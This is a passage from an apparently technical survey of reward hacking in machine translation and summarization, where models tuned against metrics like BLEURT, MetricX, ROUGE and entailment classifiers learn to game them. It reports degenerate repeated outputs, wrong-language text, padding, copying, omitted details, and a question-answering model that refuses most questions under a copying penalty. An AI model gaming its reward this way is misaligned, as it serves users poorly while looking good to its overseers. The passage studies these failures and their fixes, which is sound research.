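A BLEU loss of 100 percent means the score fell to zero. Some metrics fell by more than 100 percent because their scores can be negative. A fall of 435 percent, for example, would take a COMET score from 0.40 to −1.34. The metrics start from different points on different scales, so the percentages are comparable within a column but not across a row. BLEU started at 28.4, so tuning to COMET lowered it by 4.2 points.

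The model tuned to BLEURT had largely stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced the hotel review mentioned earlier, garbled German praise for the location and the staff, 689 times. A version with one letter capitalized differently appeared 386 times, so the two made up 36 percent of the output. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the output as entropy. The reference translations reached 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, while the tuned model's output reached 6.58, equivalent to an even spread over about 96 different sentences. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

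Yan and colleagues trace the review to biased training data. The parallel corpus contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and they suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. They attribute BARTScore's weakness to its design, since a metric based on probability gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. The German-to-English model tuned to BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!" These explanations are plausible, but nobody retrained BLEURT without the hotel reviews to check.

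BLEURT was safe to optimize in some translation directions but not others. From English to Chinese, BLEURT rose 29 percent while BLEU fell 97 percent. English to Finnish was an intermediate case, with BLEU down by half and COMET down by only 8 percent. In all three directions into English, BLEURT and COMET rose together and BLEU fell by at most 7 percent. A developer who tested BLEURT as a reward only on translation into English would have had no warning of the failure from English to Chinese.

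There was little warning early in the English-to-German run either. Before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all rose while BLEU and BERTScore fell. The COMET-tuned model ended with nearly the same pattern of scores. COMET peaked after 550 training steps, whereas BLEURT kept rising for 5,750, so the model probably found no comparable way to exploit COMET.

The COMET-tuned translations were not necessarily better. Yan and colleagues suggest that these translations were closer to the references in meaning and differed mainly in wording, but the researchers had no human ratings to confirm this. UniTE's agreement with COMET adds little evidence because the two metrics share an encoder. Yan and colleagues also point out that their method can't reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

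### What quality estimation overlooks

Universal translations are an extreme failure, but reference-free metrics also have more ordinary weaknesses. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found some of these in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, when they used such metrics as the only reward. In one example, a Chinese phrase introduces the rules for drinking Red Label whisky. The metric, an early relative of COMETKiwi, gave the correct English translation 2.84. It gave 4.58 to a translation into German, the wrong language, and 5.60 to an English translation that added five invented rules.

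Newer metrics have the same problem. In an example from *Mending the Holes*, reference-free MetricX gave low error scores to three bad answers to a request to translate a French sentence into German. On a scale where 25 is the worst, a German translation with added content scored 0.29, an Italian translation 0.35, and a French paraphrase of the source 0.37. MetricX's input includes only the source and the output, not the language the user asked for.

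Metrics that work with or without a reference can be vulnerable to repeated translations. MetricX and XCOMET were trained on inputs that sometimes had a reference attached after the translation. When researchers trained a very small Qwen model with a reference-free reward, it began to write every translation twice. The metric apparently processed the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The researchers' larger models did not do this.

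Training can quickly turn such errors from rare to dominant. In each round, He and colleagues had the model translate about a thousand sentences eight times each, then trained it on the translation of each sentence that the metric scored highest. Suppose 2 percent of translations are in the wrong language and the metric always scores them above the others. At least one of the eight candidates will be in the wrong language for $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15 percent, of sentences, and those errors will all enter the new training data. If the model reproduces that share, the next round gives $1 - 0.85^8$, or 73 percent. Real metrics don't always score the error highest and models don't copy their training data exactly, but this helps explain why He and colleagues saw error rates stay low for much of the training and then surge.

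They tried this on NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model, with four language directions in one run:

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
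| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

Many outputs were in the wrong language. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points even though it compared the outputs with a correct Ukrainian reference. He et al. suspect that COMET shares a weakness with the reward, which belongs to the same family. BLEURT, which comes from another developer, fell sharply. English to Ukrainian improved on all three metrics, which the averages don't show, so a single verdict on this model would be wrong for at least one direction.

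The same kinds of error can have a much smaller effect on average scores. He and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on these four directions, with a related metric as the reward. COMET rose from 74.3 to 77.1 and BLEURT from 58.6 to 61.5, while chrF fell from 38.2 to 37.3. When they repeated the training without candidates that were in the wrong language or unusually long or short, the model reached 79.1 on COMET, 64.8 on BLEURT and 43.0 on chrF. Filtering by length may raise chrF directly by favoring outputs about as long as a typical reference, but that would not explain the gains on COMET and BLEURT. The first run had probably learned a good deal of bad behavior that barely showed in its average scores, and its chrF loss of less than one point could easily have been mistaken for an effect of freer wording.

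### Closing the gaps in the reward

He and colleagues' filter has two rules. The output must be in the requested language, as judged by a language identification program. The ratio of the output's length to the source's must fall within a range that covers the most common half of the ratios in the original training data. A candidate that breaks either rule gets a reward of minus infinity, so the model never trains on it.

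With these rules, the NLLB model that had collapsed reached averages of 79.3 on COMET, 65.9 on BLEURT and 49.8 on chrF, all well above its scores before tuning. The rules can't detect a fluent translation of the right length that states something false. This may be why they did not help NLLB on English, German and Chinese when UniTE was the reward. In that case, COMET rose from 76.5 to 77.1, but BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 60.5.

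Professional translators compared the LLaMA model's translations from before and after it was trained with the rules. They judged the later translation better or equal in 92.5 percent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 percent from Chinese to English. Because those figures include ties, they show that training seldom made a translation worse, but show less clearly how often it made one better. He and colleagues ran no such comparison for the low-resource languages, where exploitation had been most severe.

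*Mending the Holes* builds the checks into the reward itself. Its method, called WALAR, needs only source texts, which makes it attractive for languages with few human translations. With MetricX as an error score, the reward for translating $x$ as $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ -\text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

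The $F_1$ term comes from word alignment, which uses embeddings to match words in the output with words of similar meaning in the source. $P$ is the share of output words that have a match in the source, and $R$ is the share of source words that have a match in the output. Added text lowers $P$, and omissions lower $R$.

If 9 of 10 source words have matches in a ten-word translation, $F_1$ is 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the model then appends ten invented words, $P$ drops to 0.45 and $F_1$ to 0.6, so the bonus shrinks to 12 points. That 6-point loss outweighs the small advantage padding might gain from MetricX.

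Word alignment could also be exploited, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The reward therefore encouraged outputs that mixed languages, which the language identification program often failed to detect. To fix this, the researchers used a second program to mask foreign fragments in the output, producing $y'$, before computing the alignment. Since adding a metric to a reward can fix one weakness and create another, the developer has to examine the outputs again after each change.

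The researchers trained LLaMAX3-8B, a language model adapted for translation among about 100 languages, with parts of the reward and with the full reward. The scores below are for translation from seven representative languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, so it works across languages that divide words differently. XCOMET here compares the output with a reference translation, and outputs in the wrong language receive its lowest score.

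| Reward | spBLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens. MetricX alone ruined the model, and almost all of its output was in the wrong language.

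The third row is more useful for interpreting other experiments. After the language check, XCOMET was five points above its starting value and spBLEU was three points below. The researchers attribute this pattern to added text, whereas teams often attribute it to freer wording. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's outputs were slightly longer. The full reward raised spBLEU by nearly six points and lowered XCOMET by only 0.6, so most of the loss in spBLEU was unnecessary.

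Averaged over 1,414 language directions into and out of the seven languages, the full reward raised LLaMAX3-8B's spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49 and its XCOMET score from 64.97 to 71.34. The average rating from a Gemini 3 Flash judge, which was not used in training, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Some of the gain in neural scores comes from the model using the right language more often. About 3 percent of outputs no longer received the minimum score, which would account for roughly 2 of the 6.4 points gained on XCOMET.

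spBLEU is not a completely independent check here. The researchers chose the weight of 20 for word alignment by comparing spBLEU on validation data, partly because they distrusted the neural metrics. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 and slightly worsened both MetricX and XCOMET, while a weight of 25 worsened all three.

A comparison with NLLB-200-1.3B suggests that XCOMET may overrate the tuned model. NLLB had almost the same XCOMET score, 71.24, but was nearly five points ahead on spBLEU. It also had fewer errors according to MetricX, the metric in WALAR's reward. The spBLEU gap could reflect wording rather than quality, so the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the size of the tuned model's gain, but not to dismiss the gain.

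Human judges confirmed an improvement in both directions they evaluated. Native speakers saw translations from before and after training in random order. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42 percent of cases, called 34 percent ties, and preferred the old one in 24 percent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51, 39 and 10 percent. These are real improvements by the definition used here, but the human evaluation covered only one of the 1,414 directions in the automatic evaluation, English to Kannada.

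### A case the scores leave open

The evidence is less clear in *RIVAL*, where Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Bilibili tried to improve a model's translations of informal video subtitles. They first trained a reward model to distinguish these translations from stronger ones written by GPT-4o, which it did with 99.5 percent accuracy. But when they trained the translation model on this reward, its translations sometimes included content that was not in the source. The reward model's scores kept improving, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse.

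Li and colleagues blamed the fixed reward model, which had only learned to recognize the translation model's early mistakes. In RIVAL they therefore alternate between the two. The reward model trains on the latest translations, the translation model trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. They also tested the method on WMT data, with these results for English to Chinese:

| Stage | BLEU | COMETKiwi | BLEU, with lexical reward | COMETKiwi, with lexical reward |
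|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | | |
| Round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without the lexical reward, the first round of training raised both COMETKiwi and BLEU. Over the next two rounds, COMETKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91 while BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14, below its value before the first round. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model getting better at conveying meaning without being tied to the reference's wording.

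COMETKiwi was a held-out metric, but its rise is not strong evidence of improvement, because a reference-free metric can fail to penalize added text, the fault that appeared in the pilot run. On the subtitles, COMETKiwi rose from 66.27 to 66.49 between the second and third rounds, while GPT-4o's average rating fell from 3.68 to 3.53 out of 4 and its accuracy rating also fell. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward may have led the model in the wrong direction in that step.

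Good paraphrases, invented text or both could have produced the same two averages for the WMT translations. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three human annotators and found them consistent, but only for subtitles. To settle the WMT case, bilingual annotators would need to compare first-round and third-round translations of the same passages and mark anything the source doesn't contain.

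The lexical reward makes the answer less important for a developer. This reward comes from a second output of the reward model, which learned to predict a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference. The predictions were crude, with an average error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with them BLEU rose to 39.39 and COMETKiwi ended slightly higher than without them. From Chinese to English, the lexical reward likewise raised BLEU from 26.73 to 33.42 after three rounds, with COMETKiwi at 73.61 instead of 73.28.

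The model could therefore have achieved its COMETKiwi gain without the fall in BLEU. This doesn't prove that the earlier translations were bad, since a model can express the same meaning in words closer to the reference. BLEU had also become an optimized metric. Without other evidence, the version with the lexical reward is still the better choice, because it is no worse on the held-out metric and is less likely to have drifted from the source.

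The lexical reward did not help with languages outside the training data. In English-to-German translation, the COMETKiwi score fell from 71.53 before training to 69.81 without the lexical reward and 68.74 with it, and BLEU fell in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did more damage, so the model was probably forgetting German rather than exploiting a metric.

### When the metrics agree, or barely disagree

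Optimizing a reference-free metric does not always lower lexical scores. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two NLLB models on a reward that was half COMETKiwi and half LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. The lexical metric chrF++ was not part of the reward, but it rose in all 13 target languages, by 0.1 to about 5 points.

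They then had annotators compare 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model had produced them. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.94, annotators preferred the tuned model in 68 percent of cases and the original in 8 percent. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 0.41 to 1.98, annotators showed no significant preference. A sample of 50 could easily miss a small improvement, but agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee an improvement that readers will notice.

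Small disagreements are even harder to interpret. For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 on chrF++ and lost 0.006 on COMET, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. I doubt it, because their control experiment produced the same pattern without using a metric as the reward. When they fine-tuned the smaller model on human translations, chrF++ rose by 1.56 and COMET fell by 0.022, both several times the earlier changes. COMET may be unreliable for Yoruba.

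Even a collapse isn't always exploitation. In a long training run on Tibetan, chrF++ fell below 2, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trace this to the arithmetic of their training method. For each source, the method samples several translations and strengthens or weakens each one according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + 0.0001}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for translation $i$. Late in training, all the translations of a sentence received nearly the same reward. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turned negligible differences into large updates. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the advantages are still 91 percent as large as they would be with one of 0.1. The model was in effect learning from noise, and an earlier checkpoint from such a run could still be good.

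### Score patterns and what to check next

The table below combines these cases. Several causes can operate in the same model, so it is best to examine each language direction separately and run the quickest checks first. A program can count duplicate outputs, identify languages and compare lengths in minutes, while a review by bilingual readers may take days.

| Pattern after tuning | Likely causes | Example | Next check |
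|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized metric up, nearly all others down sharply | The same few outputs for many sources | Yan and colleagues, BLEURT as the target | Count identical and nearly identical outputs |
| Optimized metric and its relatives up, unrelated neural metric and lexical scores down sharply | An error that the related metrics share, such as the wrong language | He and colleagues, Czech to Ukrainian | Identify the language of every output |
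| Neural metrics up, lexical scores down by several points | Freer wording, or added or missing text | *Mending the Holes*, MetricX with language check; Li and colleagues, no lexical reward | Compare lengths with the source and the reference, then have bilingual readers examine the largest lexical losses |
| Neural metrics up, lexical scores down by less than a point | Freer wording, or a minority of bad outputs | He and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | Count outputs in the wrong language or of unusual length, and read a random sample |
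| All metrics up, including unrelated ones | Real improvement, perhaps too small to notice | Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, Traditional Chinese | Run a blind human comparison with the untuned model |
| Very small changes in opposite directions | Noise, or a metric that is unreliable for the language | Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, Yoruba | Repeat with other random seeds and compare with a model trained without the metric |
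| All metrics down | Forgetting or unstable training | Li and colleagues, English to German | Test earlier checkpoints and look for sudden changes in the training log |

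## Metric exploitation in summarization

A translation should convey everything in the source, but a summary has to leave most of it out, and good writers disagree about what to keep. Two good summaries of the same article can therefore differ in content as well as wording, so a low ROUGE score is even weaker evidence of poor quality than a low BLEU score is in translation. The freedom to choose what to keep also makes it easy for a summarizer to exploit some metrics by including only safe statements.

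The references are often poor as well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) examined CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles whose references are the bullet-point highlights from the news sites. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers gave these references an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50 percent longer, but adjusting for length only lowered their score to 5.68, still slightly above the references. The researchers then looked at 20 cases where labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

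XSum is a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each reference summary is the article's own introductory sentence, and the source text is the rest of the article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, report that raters judged only 23.6 percent of the references to be fully supported by the source text. A model that imitates these references learns to add facts that the source doesn't contain, and ROUGE may reward it for them.

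Researchers therefore score faithfulness to the source separately, usually with one of two kinds of factual-consistency metric. An entailment metric uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the summary follows from the source. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes how a question-answering metric picks out key phrases in the summary, generates a question about each, answers the questions from the source, and checks whether the answers match the summary. If a summary mentions a strike in May, the question might be "When is the strike?", and an answer of "June" from the source would count against the summary.

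Both kinds of metric are reference-free and start from the claims in the summary. A fact that the summary omits produces no question and no contradiction, so omitting it does not lower the score.

### Early results with ROUGE and human preferences

The best-known early case of metric exploitation in summarization is from 2017, when the models were small recurrent networks. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model on CNN/DailyMail to predict the next word of the reference summary, then continued training by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with the next-word objective. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

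| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the worst summaries. Its most common fault was ending summaries with broken sentences. One summary of a Formula 1 article ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the other two models' summaries of that article.

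The ROUGE-2 scores hinted at the damage. The reward-only model gained 3.6 points on ROUGE-L and 0.9 on ROUGE-2, while the mixed model gained 1.4 and 1.0. The reward-only model's extra 2.2 points on ROUGE-L, the optimized metric, came with no extra gain on ROUGE-2, the most closely related metric. This sign was easy to miss because all three ROUGE scores had risen.

One response was to change the reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) combined ROUGE-L with question-answering metrics and reports a significant improvement in relevance according to human raters. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would prefer.

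To test how far they could optimize this reward, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an early version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the predicted preferences ran opposite to the labelers' real ones. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a neural network as the judge, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used human judges.

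ROUGE was an even weaker target than the learned rewards. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 2,048 candidates, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less useful for comparing summaries as their quality improved. Given two summaries from the same ordinary model, it gave the higher score to the one labelers preferred about 57 percent of the time, but for the model trained on human feedback this dropped to about 50 percent, which is chance.

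In summarization, too, a model can improve while its lexical score falls slightly. On the Reddit posts, the models trained on human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than those trained without it. Yet labelers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained without feedback.

### Three faithful summaries

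A short example shows what a faithfulness score leaves out. Take this invented news item:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for six months. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March. Buses will use a longer route through the market square. The repairs will cost 2 million dollars.

Suppose the reference is "Mill Road bridge will shut for half a year so that workers can fix cracks in its supports", and three models write these summaries:

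- **Copied:** Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March.
- **Vague:** The council made a decision about a bridge.
- **Good:** Repairs to cracked supports will close Mill Road bridge for six months, divert buses and cost 2 million dollars.

The item has four key points: the six-month closure, the cracks, the bus detour and the cost. Coverage is the number of these that a summary includes. Several papers instead use "coverage" for the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source, which the table calls source overlap. Density measures how long the copied passages are. Each word in the summary scores the length of the copied run it belongs to, or zero if it is new, and density is the average score.

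| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Coverage | Source overlap | Density | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 28.6 | yes | 1 of 4 | 100% | 10.0 | 10 |
| Vague | 15.4 | yes | 0 of 4 | 63% | 0.6 | 8 |
| Good | 32.4 | yes | 4 of 4 | 84% | 3.1 | 19 |

All three summaries are faithful, so a perfect faithfulness metric would give them the same score. A real metric might rank the good summary last because an entailment classifier could penalize it for connecting the closure with the repairs, which the source implies but doesn't quite state. ROUGE barely separates the good summary from the copied one, because the reference happens to mention the cracks and leaves out the buses and the cost.

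Density identifies the copied summary but makes the vague one look original. Length is a reason to suspect both, though a short summary can be excellent. Only coverage ranks the three summaries correctly by a wide margin, and it is the only measure that requires someone to decide what matters in the source.

### Copying

A summarizer can easily stay faithful to its source by copying sentences from it. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced one of the question-answering metrics, notes that summarizers that copy are largely faithful for this reason, and that models make more factual errors as they reword more. A higher faithfulness score may therefore reflect more copying rather than a better understanding of the source.

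Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, separated the two using Gigaword, a dataset in which models write a headline from an article's first sentence. They sorted the training examples into four groups by how much the headline overlapped with the source, then trained one model on each group without doing anything else to make it faithful. Three annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles. The last three rows show a method that discards training examples the model predicts very poorly, a method that trains only on words that pass a factuality metric called DAE, and the researchers' own selector, which picks the least extractive output that a classifier labels faithful.

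| Model | Source overlap | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-overlap quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Highest-overlap quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Discarding hard examples | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Training on words that pass DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

The four quarter models form a curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can gain just by choosing training data with more copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's distance above or below this curve its effective faithfulness. Discarding hard examples raised faithfulness by 3.8 points over training on all data, but the resulting model is 0.6 points below the curve. If we draw straight lines between the quarter models, a model with the same source overlap should reach 87.8 percent. The selector is about 2.5 points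 above the curve.

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their results don't quite establish this. Along the curve, the rise in overlap from 76.1 to 79.6 percent accounts for only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points. The results do show that the method did no better than training on more extractive examples. With 200 articles, differences of a point or two could also be noise.

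The metrics themselves are biased toward copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two trained entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE, with human faithfulness ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail. It also compared them with density, which measures how much a summary copies long spans from its source. FactCC correlated 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE correlated 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone ranked 81 percent of the system pairs correctly, slightly more than FactCC or DAE.

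Among systems that people rated as highly faithful and that copied relatively little, the accuracy of both metrics fell from about 80 to 38 percent. Some loss of accuracy is expected because those systems are close in quality, but random noise would lower it only to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric whose internal representation contained as little information about density as possible. It ranked 85 percent of all pairs correctly and 59 percent of the difficult pairs.

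So even if a developer tunes a summarizer to only one factual-consistency metric, a second can rise with it because the model copies more. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) recommends using reference-free metrics to diagnose model behavior but not to measure progress, partly because developers can optimize them directly. The warning is sensible, but a summarization team that follows it has to rely on references that may be worse than the model's outputs.

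### Leaving things out

The most extreme case of brevity comes from Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a summarizer on clusters of related articles. Each summary had to be faithful to every article in its cluster, and the reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79 percent accuracy on held-out data. After training, more than 90 percent of the summaries were at most two tokens long.

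The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier never learned how to score a shorter one. Other rewards fail because their training data contains a misleading pattern, either through annotators' mistakes or by accident. Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of annotation mistakes with Sudoku puzzles, where validity is easy to check. In a dataset of a million labeled grids, they labeled 500 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. The resulting classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on test data. A model trained on its scores soon ended about 85 percent of its grids in 7 and got a reward above 0.8, but fewer than 15 percent of its grids were valid. A faithfulness metric's average accuracy therefore provides little assurance that the metric is safe to optimize.

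Roit and colleagues got a much better result using an entailment classifier as the reward. They tuned T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on XSum with two settings, one of which had a weaker KL penalty and more random sampling than the other. Three raters judged summaries of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for any slight fault.

| Measure | Before tuning | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
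|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (the reward) | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Q², a question-answering metric | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Source overlap | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Raters: supported by the source | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: contains the important information | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

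With the weaker penalty, raters found the summaries better supported, more relevant and more concise, so this was a real improvement. The automatic results could easily be mistaken for exploitation, because ROUGE fell by 3.5 points and the summaries became 18 percent shorter and reused more of the source's words. The entailment score was much too high as a measure of faithfulness, at 94.7 percent against the raters' 56.6 percent, but its gain of 31 points was close to the 29-point gain in the raters' judgments.

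Many of the remaining errors did not lower the reward. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier probably accepted such additions because it had learned the same background knowledge.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries from the stronger-penalty run whose entailment verdict had changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had "returned to Earth". These edits are reasonable when a summary has too many doubtful details, but the same process can remove too much information. When the researchers applied the method to T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Entailment rose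 for both models, but summary length distinguished the collapse from the improvement.

### Results with current models

These studies are from 2023 or earlier and use models that are small or old by today's standards, but more recent work finds the same pattern. Ye and colleagues sampled pairs of similar summaries from four models, the newest of which were Llama 3.2 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, and scored them with two factuality metrics. They removed the pairs on which the metrics didn't prefer the same summary, which were 27 to 37 percent of the data, and used the remaining pairs for direct preference optimization.

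Two held-out factuality metrics, AlignScore and FactCC, rose for all four models on both XSum and Reddit posts, and ROUGE-L fell in all eight cases. For BART, the oldest model, AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6 while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. Llama's scores changed much less, with AlignScore rising from 86.1 to 88.7 and ROUGE-L falling from 19.2 to 18.3.

GPT-4o mini then compared the overall quality of summaries from before and after tuning. It rated the earlier ones higher in seven of the eight cases and gave their greater detail as the reason. Ye and colleagues consider the missing details unnecessary and the trade-off acceptable. They may be right, since both datasets call for single-sentence summaries. But a model can also exploit a factuality metric by dropping details, and the main results include no measure of length, copying or coverage that could show whether this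 happened. The held-out metrics are also weak evidence of real improvement. Both are based on entailment, like one of the metrics used for tuning, and FactCC is one of the two metrics that Durmus and colleagues found to favor copied text.

The clearest current evidence comes from a neighboring task, answering questions from retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of sentences that the passages support. If a share $\rho$ of the sentences is copied, and copied and original sentences are supported at rates $s_c$ and $s_a$, the reward is

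$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, the source passages did not support 12.2 percent of newly written sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones. At those rates, a model could raise its share of supported sentences from 87.8 to 98.1 percent by copying every sentence instead of none, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences of its own.

Qwen3.5-9B fully exploited this. In the table, a sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. "Correct answers" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, a rough measure of coverage.

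| Training | Supported (the reward) | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model gave short, copied answers. Adding a penalty for copying stopped the copying, but the model then refused most questions. A team that measured only copying would have ranked this model best of the four, although it gave the fewest correct answers.

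Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward that compares individual sentences instead of whole answers and credits only those that are original, informative and supported. After training with this reward, Qwen3.5-9B copied less and wrote more supported sentences of its own. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, human annotators found 24.8 percent of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 percent. They also preferred the trained model's answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, an encouraging difference that could be chance.

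A reward that includes coverage reverses the incentive. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer to compress an AI agent's history, and tests each summary by having a model reconstruct hidden parts of the history from it. An LLM judge rates the precision and recall of the reconstruction, and the reward is

$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $Q$ is the average of precision plus recall, $|S|$ is the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum allowed. Without the second term, the model could do well by keeping nearly everything. In the bridge example, copying all 42 words of the source would be just as faithful and complete as the good summary of 19 words, and only a length penalty would separate them.

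Training on a metric does not always lead to exploitation. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries from models rewarded for matching the topics of the source documents. They found no excessive repetition of topic words, which they attribute partly to the length penalty. However, *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained to write user profiles hacked one of its rewards, and that an LLM judge rated that model's profiles as less accurate and less concise.

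In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), both human raters and LLM judges found current models' summaries polished but less informative than human-written ones. Tuning such a model to a faithfulness metric alone adds pressure to leave out even more information.

### Adjusting for length and copying

Length and copying can also mislead human judges, who may prefer a summary simply because it is longer. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression on their human comparisons. In their method, the odds that people prefer model $i$'s summary to model $j$'s depend on the two models and on the ratio of the lengths $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$:

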